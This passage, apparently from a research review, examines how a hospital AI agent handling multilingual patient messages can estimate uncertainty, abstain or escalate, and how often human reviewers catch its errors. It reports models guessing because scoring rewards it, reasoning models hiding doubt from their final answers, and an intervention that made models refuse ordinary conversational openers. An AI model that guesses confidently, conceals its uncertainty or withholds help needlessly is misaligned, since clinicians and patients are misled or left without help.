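| XLM-R-large, a smaller model trained for the task | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
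| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini, trained on 171,511 examples | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

SynCED-EnDe contains errors that its makers planted and people then checked, while the 2021 set has subtler changes of meaning. GPT-4o was almost perfect on the planted errors and poor on the subtle ones. A hospital that tested a detector by deleting a few negations could therefore badly overestimate how well it works. The last row probably overestimates performance too, because the training examples came from the same three collections as the test sentences. Newer models may do better on subtle errors. English and German are among the easiest languages to test, so these results are weak evidence of how well detection would work in Somali.

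### Asking questions of a back-translation

A nurse who reads only English can't judge a Vietnamese reply, but she can judge a version translated back into English. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, make this check more systematic:

1. A language model lists the facts in the English source and writes questions about them.
2. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
3. A language model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
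4. Answers that differ are a warning of a possible error.

For the reply to the woman with black stool, the questions might be where she should go, when, and what she should bring. If the Vietnamese text omits "now", the two answers to "when" will differ. The nurse would see how the error could affect the patient, which she could not learn from a score of 0.7.

The method separated harmless from harmful changes well when researchers planted the errors in COVID-19 texts. Agreement between answers averaged 0.815 after a spelling error and 0.496 after a change in meaning. The gap was much smaller on real machine translations of biomedical texts from the BioMQM collection, where agreement averaged 0.736 for translations with no significant error and 0.688 for those with a critical one.

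Ki and colleagues also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each BioMQM translation. AskQE's decisions matched those based on professional annotations in 75.75% of cases, compared with 59.57% to 68.85% for the other quality estimation methods. But a much cruder rule, with a threshold of five mismatched answers, matched them in 74.19%. Since the system asked only 3.4 questions per text on average, that rule must have accepted nearly every translation. AskQE's advantage over accepting all of them may therefore be very small.

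Back-translation can also hide a translation error by reversing it. If the agent translates *phân* as "fertiliser", translating that back may produce *phân* again, and every answer will match. The study covered only translation out of English, so it supports using the method on outgoing replies more than on patients' messages.

### Checking claims against the source

For a simplified text or a summary, a system can split the output into separate claims and test whether the source supports each one. For example, the claim "bleeding for three days" fails if the original message doesn't say so. The amount of checking grows with the number of claims, and the checker may make mistakes.

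Recent results for simplified text are poor. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) describes an entry in SimpleText, a competition on simplifying scientific writing. The system combined a trained classifier, a similarity measure, a model that tests whether one text follows from another, and Llama 3.3 70B as a judge. On 3,379 items, it was 91% accurate at detecting content with no basis in the source.

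That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because the paper's other results imply that about 90% of the items had the same label. A program that gave every item that label would have been about 90% accurate. The system's AUROC was only 0.68. It was 0.64 when the system had to search for matching passages instead of receiving the source, so having the right source made little difference.

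In a second task, the system had to identify the type of error in a simplified sentence. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, ranged from 0.28 to 0.37 for the four types of error and was 0.76 for sentences without an error. These scores are far too low to replace the pharmacist who compares the two texts line by line. A newer system might do better in a hospital, since Llama 3.3 is an old model and scientific abstracts are unlike discharge letters.

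### Why omissions leave so little trace

Most signals are based on the words in the output, so they have nothing to measure when something is left out. This would happen if the translation of the woman's message omitted "My stool has turned black" but was otherwise perfect.

| Signal | Likely effect of the missing sentence |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | At most, one unlikely word where the text skips ahead |
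| Stated confidence | None, unless the model compares the translation with the source again |
| Repeated samples | Disagreement if some samples include the sentence, and none if they all omit it |
| Quality estimation | A lower score, but perhaps only slightly lower in a long text |
| Questions about the source | A missing answer, if one of the questions is about her stool |
| Checking the output's claims against the source | None, because the source supports every claim that remains |

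The most promising solution is to reverse the last check, by listing the claims in the source and looking for each one in the output. This works better for translation and simplification than for summaries. In a summary, the check would flag both the missing question about Thursday and the missing black stool, and something would still have to decide which omission matters.

### Calibration across languages

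Most research on calibration has used English. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. On MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 15 languages, Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages.

| Language | Llama 3: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
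|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 4.6% | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 52.0% | 18.2% | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 28.3% | 0.62 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 23.8% | 0.61 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 8.2% | 0.58 |

Yoruba has the second-lowest calibration error in the table and the worst ranking. The error is low because Llama 3's confidence was about as low as its accuracy, which was little better than guessing among four options. A hospital that looked only at calibration error might conclude that Llama 3 was safer in Yoruba than in Spanish.

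The direction of the error also varied. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, which in a hospital would cause unnecessary escalations. Aya, built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, which would hide mistakes. Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had almost the same ECE in English (12.1%) and elsewhere (13.7%), but its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73. For all eight families, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well outside English.

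Zhou and colleagues reduced the calibration error without retraining the models. They took confidence from layers shortly before the last, where the way models represent meaning seems to depend less on the language, and then corrected it separately for each language. The method requires access to the model's internal layers, which commercial services rarely give.

Poor calibration also affects which questions get passed to a larger model. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, used small models' confidence to make this decision in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They measured how well low confidence identified the errors that the larger model would correct, on the same scale as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.705 for sorting texts by topic and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but only 0.510 for questions that required knowledge and reasoning,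 on which the small models were often highly confident and wrong. Low confidence may therefore be least useful when the small model lacks the knowledge it needs.

When questions in all languages were ranked together by confidence, the share passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Passing on the same share in each language removed the difference and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, so the gap may be a different size in larger models. A hospital should still check each language separately, because an average based mostly on Spanish could hide a failure in Vietnamese.

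### How doubt disappears along a chain

In the token example, the model gave "stool" a probability of 0.55. Suppose that figure is well calibrated. The agent passes "My stool has turned black" to the summariser, which writes "Black stool" with a probability of 0.99. That number is reasonable, because "Black stool" is almost certainly a good summary of the sentence the summariser received. But the nurse wants to know whether the summary matches what the woman wrote, and the chance of that is still only about 55%. The 0.99 doesn't include the earlier uncertainty because the agent passed on the text without the 0.55.

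*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes the remedy as carrying the uncertainty forward as part of the case and updating it at each step, instead of calculating it from scratch. The simplest method is a written note, such as "stool (possibly fertiliser)". *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version called Uncertainty-Aware Memory, which adds the agent's confidence and an explanation to the history that later steps read. It needs no extra calls to the model, but it inherits the faults of stated confidence. A summariser might also delete the note as an unimportant detail, so the program around the model should store it separately.

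Multiplying the confidence of each step is an alternative, but it magnifies any overconfidence. Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four questions. The calibration error was 16% to 20% for single steps and 36% to 53% for whole chains. In the one condition where they separated the causes, accumulated overconfidence raised the estimate by 47 points and dependence between the steps raised it by 5. A hospital that wants to multiply confidences should therefore calibrate each step first.

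SAUP, a more elaborate method from 2024, gives more weight to the uncertainty of steps that seem pivotal, as *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains. SAUP improved AUROC by up to 20% compared with considering only the last step, but it needs examples from the same kind of task, labeled with the correct outcomes.

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) separates the uncertainty that arises within a step from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. It samples several possible decisions at each step. If the samples differ widely, the next step inherits more uncertainty, and if they are identical it inherits none. On computer tasks in the AgentBench benchmark, UProp averaged an AUROC of 0.771 across five models, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, it scored 0.628 against 0.593. These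 gains are modest for the amount of sampling required. The standard setting uses ten runs with ten samples at each step, so a five-step chain would need about 500 outputs for a single message.

Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. The longest runs were in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to find and move objects.

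| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Stated chance of success, steps 1–10 | 12 points too low | 30 points too high |
| Stated chance of success, steps 41–50 | 42 points too high | 83 points too high |
| AUROC of the stated chance | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC of a forecast from the number of steps taken | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| Stated confidence in the first wrong action | 86% | 84% |

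The agents became far too optimistic late in a run, when most of the runs still going were heading for failure. Averaging over all the steps partly hid this for Qwen, because it was too pessimistic early on. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance, since it tended to give a higher probability of success to runs that failed. Correcting Llama's forecasts afterwards almost eliminated the calibration error but left the AUROC at 0.498, because the correction gave every case effectively the same probability.

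A chain of hospital tasks with a fixed number of steps is more like the shorter test that Lin and colleagues ran with Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 300 questions that took 2.7 steps on average. In that test, the model's stated chance of being correct ranked the runs better than the step count did. The stated chance was still about 25 percentage points too high in the early steps, although the model answered 72% of the questions correctly.

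Combining several signals may help, but the evidence is limited. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) combined token probabilities, agreement between samples, format checks and the risk of each action to decide which steps a small model should pass to a larger one. On 100 multi-step tasks, this raised the success rate from 48% to 69%. Passing on the same share of steps at random raised it to 60%, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.108).

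None of these tests used a chain that translates, summarises and routes. A hospital could try a simpler version of the sampling idea on such a chain by translating the message five times and running the later steps on each translation. If all five versions reach the triage nurse as urgent, the doubt about one word doesn't affect the routing, but it does if the version with "fertiliser" goes to the appointments desk. This takes 15 model calls instead of three, and it fails if all five translations contain the same mistake.

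## When to answer, ask, abstain or escalate

When a translation has a 2% chance of being wrong, the agent's choice should depend on how much harm an error would do, what a review costs and how often the reviewer finds the mistake. The agent can carry on if the message is about parking, but a person should probably look at it first if it is about a blood thinner.

### When a review is worth its cost

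The basic rule for when a machine should decline to classify a case comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-category version. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for declining, the machine should decline any case where its chance of being wrong is above *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and declines everything in between.

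In a hospital, a rejected case goes to a reviewer who may also miss the error, so the rule also needs a term, *d*, for the share of errors the reviewer catches. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains a harmful error, *H* the harm the error would do and *c* the cost of a review.

Expected cost without review = *pH*

Expected cost with review = *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*

Review is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, which is when

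*p* > *c*/(*dH*)

Suppose a review costs 5, an error does harm valued at 2,000, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The hospital should then review any message whose chance of a harmful error is above the threshold of 5/(0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.3%.

If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, each review prevents less harm, so the threshold for review doubles to about 0.6% and fewer messages are reviewed. For a message with a 1% chance of error, the expected loss is 20 without review, 9 with the better reviewer and 17 with the worse one. The better reviewer's 80% catch rate may be optimistic. When three pharmacists checked GPT-4's rewritten drug guidelines, each found on average only about half of the problems that at least one of them flagged.

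The threshold also varies widely between messages. It is 31% for a question about parking, where an error does 20 worth of harm. For a medical message, it rises from 0.3% to 2.5% if the only available reviewer is a night interpreter who costs 40. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) likewise lets the cost of rejection vary by case. That cost has to include any harm from waiting, which could outweigh everything else if the patient is bleeding. Sending the approved night message first reduces that harm.

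The hardest number to obtain is *p*, but the system only needs to know which side of the threshold it falls on. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true value is 88% or 96%. This answers the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

That helps less when the threshold is 0.3%. A hospital would have to check about 960 messages from a group and find no harmful errors to show with 95% confidence that the group's rate of harmful errors is below the threshold.

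### When staff can review only 60 messages a day

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 messages a day and an error in any of them would do 2,000 worth of harm. In this invented example, 20 messages have a 10% chance of a harmful error, 80 have a 2% chance, 300 have 0.5% and 600 have 0.1%. The rule would send the 400 riskiest to a reviewer. If staff can review only 60, they should review the 20 with a 10% chance and 40 of the 80 with a 2% chance. This prevents 4,480 worth of expected harm a day, compared with 8,160 if they could review all 400.

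The effective threshold has risen from 0.3% to 2%. One more review would cost 5 and prevent 32 worth of harm, which is a good reason to hire another reviewer. If the harm differs between messages, staff should rank them by *p* × *d* × *H* rather than *p* alone, so that a medical message with a 1% chance of error comes before a parking question with a 30% chance.

A risk–coverage curve shows what the hospital gains by escalating more. Coverage is the share of cases the agent handles without escalating, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. For the 1,000 messages, the curve passes through these points:

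| Messages escalated | Coverage | Expected errors in the rest | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.7 | 0.57% |
| 20 | 98% | 3.7 | 0.38% |
| 60 | 94% | 2.9 | 0.31% |
| 100 | 90% | 2.1 | 0.23% |
| 400 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.10% |

The first 20 escalations remove two expected errors from the agent's workload, while the last 300 remove only 1.5. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which builds on Chow's work, describes the same diminishing returns. The curve falls this steeply only if the scores rank messages well. If they rank no better than chance, escalating more messages doesn't change the error rate among the rest.

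A curve also applies only to the kind of message the hospital used to draw it, so the hospital should draw a separate curve for each language. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of missing information by putting 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Without the detail, the models answered fewer questions (coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%) but got a larger share of their answers wrong (selective risk rose from 39.1% to 52.0%), so low coverage is not in itself a sign of caution.

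### Choosing the right reviewer

So far *d* has been a single number, but reviewers are good at different things. In learning to defer, developers train the system on past cases that include the model's output, the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. The system learns which cases each reviewer handles better than the model, and defers only those.

Suppose a medical message has a 3% chance of a harmful error, so the expected harm is 60. The table shows the harm each reviewer would prevent, minus the cost of the review. The catch rates are again invented.

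| Source of the doubt | Nurse who reads no Vietnamese (cost 5) | Vietnamese interpreter (cost 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether *phân* means stool or fertiliser | Catches 10%: gain of 1 | Catches 90%: gain of 14 |
| Whether the dose is safe | Catches 70%: gain of 37 | Catches 20%: loss of 28 |

A system that considered only its own uncertainty might send both cases to the nurse, whose time costs less. But few hospitals have enough past decisions in Vietnamese to estimate these rates, and the estimates go out of date when staff or models change. *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025) covers a case in which one translation system defers to another based on estimated quality. This is easier because developers can run both systems on every text, whereas an interpreter can review only a few.

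### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities to build a set of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Suppose the router gives a probability to each of four urgency levels, and the hospital wants the set to contain the correct level for 90% of messages.

1. Clinicians label a few hundred past messages that the router did not see in training.
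2. For each message, the hospital subtracts the probability the router gave to the correct level from 1. A high result means the router considered the right answer unlikely.
3. The hospital finds the value that about 90% of these results do not exceed, say 0.85.
4. For a new message, the set includes every level with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the router gives 55% to "now", 30% to "today", 10% to "this week" and 5% to "routine", the set contains "now" and "today". The agent could act alone when the set has one level and escalate when it has more. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to medical exam questions with a 90% target. Models with larger sets tended to be less accurate, which supports using set size as a reason to abstain.

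The guarantee holds only on average across all messages. If 90% of messages are in Spanish and the set contains the right level for 94% of them, the overall rate can still be 90% when the rate for all other languages is only 54%. *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023) found similar imbalances between language pairs and corrected them with a version of the method that equalises coverage across groups. Calibrating each language separately takes many labelled messages. A 99% target needs at least 99 per language and a 99.7% target at least 333, because with fewer the set has to include every level. The guarantee also doesn't apply specifically to sets with one level, so the router may be wrong more than 10% of the time when it narrows the choice to a single level.

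The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means roughly that the new messages come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, used conformal methods to put intervals around translation quality scores in six language pairs, and confirmed that these methods perform best only when this assumption holds. The assumption fails if a clinic with many Somali patients joins the portal, or if an outbreak changes what patients write about. The router's output would not reveal this, so staff have to keep labelling a sample of new messages.

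### Asking, checking, retrying or stopping

Escalation is only one way to deal with doubt, and often not the cheapest.

| Response | When it fits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient | Only she knows the answer, such as when her stool turned black. | She is too ill to reply, or the agent mistranslates the question. |
| Check a record or dictionary | The hospital already has the fact, such as her prescribed dose. | The record is out of date. |
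| Retry | The output has the wrong format or looks like a random slip. | The model makes the same mistake every time. |
| Abstain | A missing output would do less harm than a wrong one. | Nobody notices that it is missing. |
| Escalate | The case needs skill or authority that the agent lacks, or an error would be very harmful. | Nobody is free to take the case. |

An agent can use several of these at once. For example, it can look up the woman's prescribed dose while the nurse opens her message.

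*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests a method for deciding when a customer service agent should ask the user, look something up or act. In one example, a passenger wants a later flight. One agent asked for a ticket number that it could have looked up. Another didn't ask what "later" meant and booked the wrong flight.

At each step, their system proposes five readings of what the user wants and estimates the likely next actions under each. It then splits its uncertainty into two parts:

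Total uncertainty = disagreement between readings + average uncertainty within each reading

Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and each points firmly to a different action. The total uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.69, all of it from disagreement between the readings, so the agent should ask the user. If both readings leave the same two actions equally likely, the total is again 0.69, but the agent should check the facts, because asking the user to choose a reading would not help. The system asks the user when disagreement is above 0.25, checks the facts when the remaining uncertainty is above 0.20, and otherwise acts. It considers disagreement first because what it needs to look up may depend on what the user wants.

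| Agent built on Qwen3-8B | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| No separate asking or checking | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Can only ask | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Can only check | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Chooses between asking, checking and acting | 28.2% | 21.3 |

With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the completion rate rose from 37.1% to 48.2%. More than half the tasks still failed, and the system could not hand a case to a person.

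Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from the same benchmark by where the missing information was. It was in the company's systems or policies in 89.1% of steps and had to come from the user in the other 10.9%. The share found in records would probably be lower in a hospital, where some information, such as the colour of a patient's stool this morning, isn't in any database. The result is still a good reason to search the records before questioning someone who is ill.

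### Two thresholds and a checking band

With a single threshold, a case just below it is treated as safe and a case just above it as needing a person's attention. StepGate, the October 2026 method that Younesi tested for passing work from a small model to a larger one, uses two thresholds for the estimated chance of failure. Below the lower threshold, the small model's action goes ahead. Above the upper one, the larger model takes over the step. Between the two, the small model produces several more versions, the system compares them, and the small model may revise its action once. This limits computation-heavy checks to doubtful cases. The thresholds are stricter for actions that change something, such as sending an email.

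On 52 single-step tasks, the small model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) succeeded in 67.3% of cases and the larger model (Qwen2.5-7B) in 92.3%. StepGate, which hands some of the small model's steps to the larger one, succeeded in 82.7% of cases and handed over 30.8% of the steps. Wrong actions with outside consequences fell from eight to two. On 100 multi-step tasks, StepGate handed over 30% of the actions and succeeded in 69% of cases, well short of the larger model's 82%. The benefit disappeared when the small model was nearly as good as the larger one. With a 3-billion-parameter small model, StepGate succeeded in 90.4% of cases, while handing over steps at random gave 90.8%.

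StepGate escalates to a larger model, not a person. A larger model is available at night and answers in seconds, but it can't take responsibility for a patient, and it may have the same gaps as the smaller model if both come from the same family. A hospital could keep the checking band and, above the upper threshold, escalate to a person instead.

The cost rule determines how wide the band should be. If an automatic check costs 0.1 and catches 30% of errors, it is worth running on any medical message with more than about a 0.02% chance of a harmful error, which includes all 1,000 messages in the example. When checks cost this little, it makes sense to have no lower threshold, unless false alarms take up too much staff time.

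### Why hard triggers belong beside the thresholds

Uncertainty thresholds miss confident errors, and they also fail when the agent should not answer at all, as with the question about Thursday's blood test. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones, and finds that a threshold on answer uncertainty does not capture both.

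Hard triggers cover these cases because they apply regardless of the system's confidence. Similarly, in Younesi's design, low uncertainty never authorises an action, and a separate policy can force the system to abstain or get a person's confirmation. The blood-thinner message should set off at least the first four triggers below, and the last two apply to what happens next.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What it forces |
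|---|---|---|
| A blood thinner and a possible sign of bleeding | *Thuốc loãng máu* ("blood thinner") and black stool | The triage nurse gets the message now. |
| A dose that differs from the prescription | Two tablets a day instead of one | A prescriber or pharmacist decides what she should take next. |
| A question about treatment or monitoring | Whether to come for Thursday's blood test | The agent does not answer it. |
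| A symptom in a language that nobody on duty reads | Vietnamese, late in the evening | The hospital calls a telephone interpreter. |
| Medical advice that is not approved text | The agent's draft reply | A nurse approves the reply or replaces it. |
| No one has accepted the case by the deadline | The clock | The system phones the next person on the list. |

If the first trigger searched for the exact phrase *phân đen*, it would miss her message, because she wrote *Phân tôi màu đen*. It should instead look for *phân* and *đen* near each other. Many people type Vietnamese without accents, so it should also match *phan* and *den*, but *den* could stand for *đến* ("come"), which would cause false alarms.

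Triggers can't replace thresholds either, since keyword rules missed most of the hazards in the Medicaid messages. The same staff also review the messages escalated by both. If reviewers can handle 60 messages a day and triggers send them 25, they have room for only 35 from the thresholds.

### How well models abstain on their own

An agent would need fewer outside rules if its model reliably declined when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked a key fact, while others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog included the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

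The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for the missing fact. It ranged from almost all on one set of questions about unknowable facts to almost none on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to flag the unsolvable ones.

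The models in AbstentionBench, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. The benchmark used an AI judge to decide what counted as abstaining, and the judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Later studies suggest that the problem remains, at least in open-weight models. When Sadi and colleagues removed the key detail from a question, the five models they tested, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, asked for it or declined to answer in only 33.7% of cases. When the models did answer, they mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption only 5.7% of the time. Across the whole test, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think".

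The researchers told those models to answer "accurately and concisely" and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which may have discouraged them from asking questions. In AbstentionBench, a prompt that described when to abstain made models abstain more often, with little loss of precision.

Machcha and colleagues found that adding an explicit option to abstain increased caution far more than removing essential information from the question did. This is worrying because missing information is the better reason to abstain, but it suggests that adding "cannot tell" to the router's list of urgency levels would be an easy improvement.

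Agents may need extra tests on rare medicines and conditions. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, and reports that their responses reliably predict how they handle rare real ones. A hospital could include a few invented drug names in its own tests and count how often the agent explains what these drugs do.

### How scoring teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models hallucinate partly because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right does better by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini guesses more than GPT-5-mini and is slightly more accurate. Developers who choose models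 by accuracy would therefore pick o4-mini, although it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors.

In an earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the researchers examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They propose deducting *L* points for a wrong answer and telling the model so in the question. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*. This is above zero only when

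*q* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

A penalty of 1 point per error makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 points makes it worthwhile above 90%. Matching the hospital's 0.3% threshold would require a penalty of about 319 points. Even a benchmark that deducts one point per error therefore rewards far more risk than the hospital should accept.

The incentive to guess is clear, but that does not show how much of models' guessing it causes. Some of the best evidence comes from changing the reward. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount in between for a safe fallback, such as "I don't know". On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1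 percentage points.

By these figures, the cautious model declined at least 73% of the problems. That is excellent behaviour for a model that can't solve most of the problems it faces, but in a hospital someone would have to handle every case it declined. The training is also sensitive to the size of the fallback reward. In a maze test with standard methods, the model learned never to fall back when the reward was 0.1, and always to fall back when it was 0.3 or more. Arora and colleagues avoided this by changing the training objective so that the model keeps an incentive to try.

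### The cost of escalating too much

Making a model more cautious can also make it unhelpful where caution isn't needed. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that strengthened an internal signal linked to abstaining. As intended, the models then abstained on 88% to 98% of questions that were ambiguous, subjective or about fast-changing facts. But they also held back more often on ordinary conversational openers. For example, one replied to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no previous conversation. The models held back on 64–90% of these openers, compared with 8–14% before the change.

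In a hospital, needless escalations make everyone wait. Suppose one nurse needs eight minutes on average for a review and so can do 60 in an eight-hour shift. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times,

Average time to a finished review = 8 minutes/(1 − share of capacity in use)

With 30 escalations a day, the average wait is 16 minutes. With 48 it is 40 minutes, and nine more escalations a day quadruple it to 160 minutes. At 60 or more, the queue keeps growing. Anyone who sets an escalation threshold therefore needs to count this delay among the drawbacks of review.

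Too many escalations can also make reviewers less careful. In the example with 1,000 messages, the 400 that exceed the 0.3% threshold contain about five harmful errors, or one per 78 messages. The 60 riskiest contain one per 21 messages. Suppose reviewers who almost never find anything start to skim, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. Reviewing 400 messages would then prevent 4,080 worth of harm, less than the 4,480 from reviewing 60 messages at the 80% rate, and would cost more than six times as much. Real reviewers may lose concentration more or less quickly than this, so a hospital that lowers its threshold should measure whether its staff still catch errors.

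Escalation is likely to burden speakers of low-resource languages most. Models are usually less certain in these languages, so a single confidence threshold escalates more of these speakers' messages, even though fewer reviewers can read them. Escalating the same share of messages in every language would leave more errors in the languages where the model is worst. Sadi and colleagues cite a related finding that models perform worse for users who seem less proficient in English.

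The cost rule can make this worse. If a review costs 5 in Spanish and 40 in Khmu, the thresholds are 0.3% and 2.5%, so the hospital would tolerate eight times the risk for a Khmu speaker because interpreters are scarce. A fairer policy is to set thresholds using the same review cost for every language and treat the extra expense as part of providing the service. The hospital then has to pay for enough interpreters, and should publish waiting times and error rates by language so that patients can see whether it has done so.

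## Whether human review and whole-system tests catch the errors

Escalation makes an agent safer only if the person who receives the case notices what is wrong. How often that happens varies widely. Professional translators can turn a poor machine translation into a good one in a few minutes, but in one exercise most doctors let through a reply that overlooked a possible blood clot.

### Translators who correct machine output

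Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, tested human review under favourable conditions. They took 20 passages, averaging 75 words, from discharge instructions at a US children's hospital and had each one translated three ways into six languages. ChatGPT-4o produced one version, a professional translator wrote another from scratch, and a different professional post-edited (checked and corrected) the ChatGPT-4o version to produce the third. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced.

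| Language | Overall quality of the edited version, compared with the professional translation | Minutes to edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Higher | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 |

Editing improved quality most in Armenian, where the machine translation was weakest. The unedited Armenian output averaged 2.4 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professional translation and 3.9 for the edited version. Across all six languages, the raters preferred the edited version in 46.5% of cases and the professional one in 28.4%. Editing took 7.1 minutes on average, less than half as long as translating from scratch, but it saved little time in Armenian because so much needed correcting.

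ChatGPT-4o's Somali translations were among its worst, yet editing them took only 3.9 minutes per passage, about a third as long as editing the Armenian ones. The edited Somali also scored lower than the professional translation for fluency and adequacy. The editor may have accepted too much of the machine's text, although translators also differ in how fast they work.

Average ratings can't show how many dangerous errors survived the editing. The researchers planted no errors, so we can't calculate what share the editors caught. The result still fits the wider literature, which Briva-Iglesias reads as favouring post-editing over both raw machine output and fully manual translation.

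### Doctors who check drafted replies

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, measured how often doctors caught errors in AI-generated replies to patients. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 replies, four of which contained a serious error. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's life-threatening diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

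Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor caught and corrected all four. Overall, the doctors caught an error in at most 28 of 80 chances, or 35%, far below the 80% catch rate in the earlier example of when a review is worth doing.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of them must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Counting edits is therefore a poor way for a hospital to measure how carefully staff review drafts. The doctors' own impressions were no more reliable, since 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

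These doctors could read both the message and the reply, had the medical knowledge to judge them and could rewrite anything. The researchers suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant and that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, also played a part.

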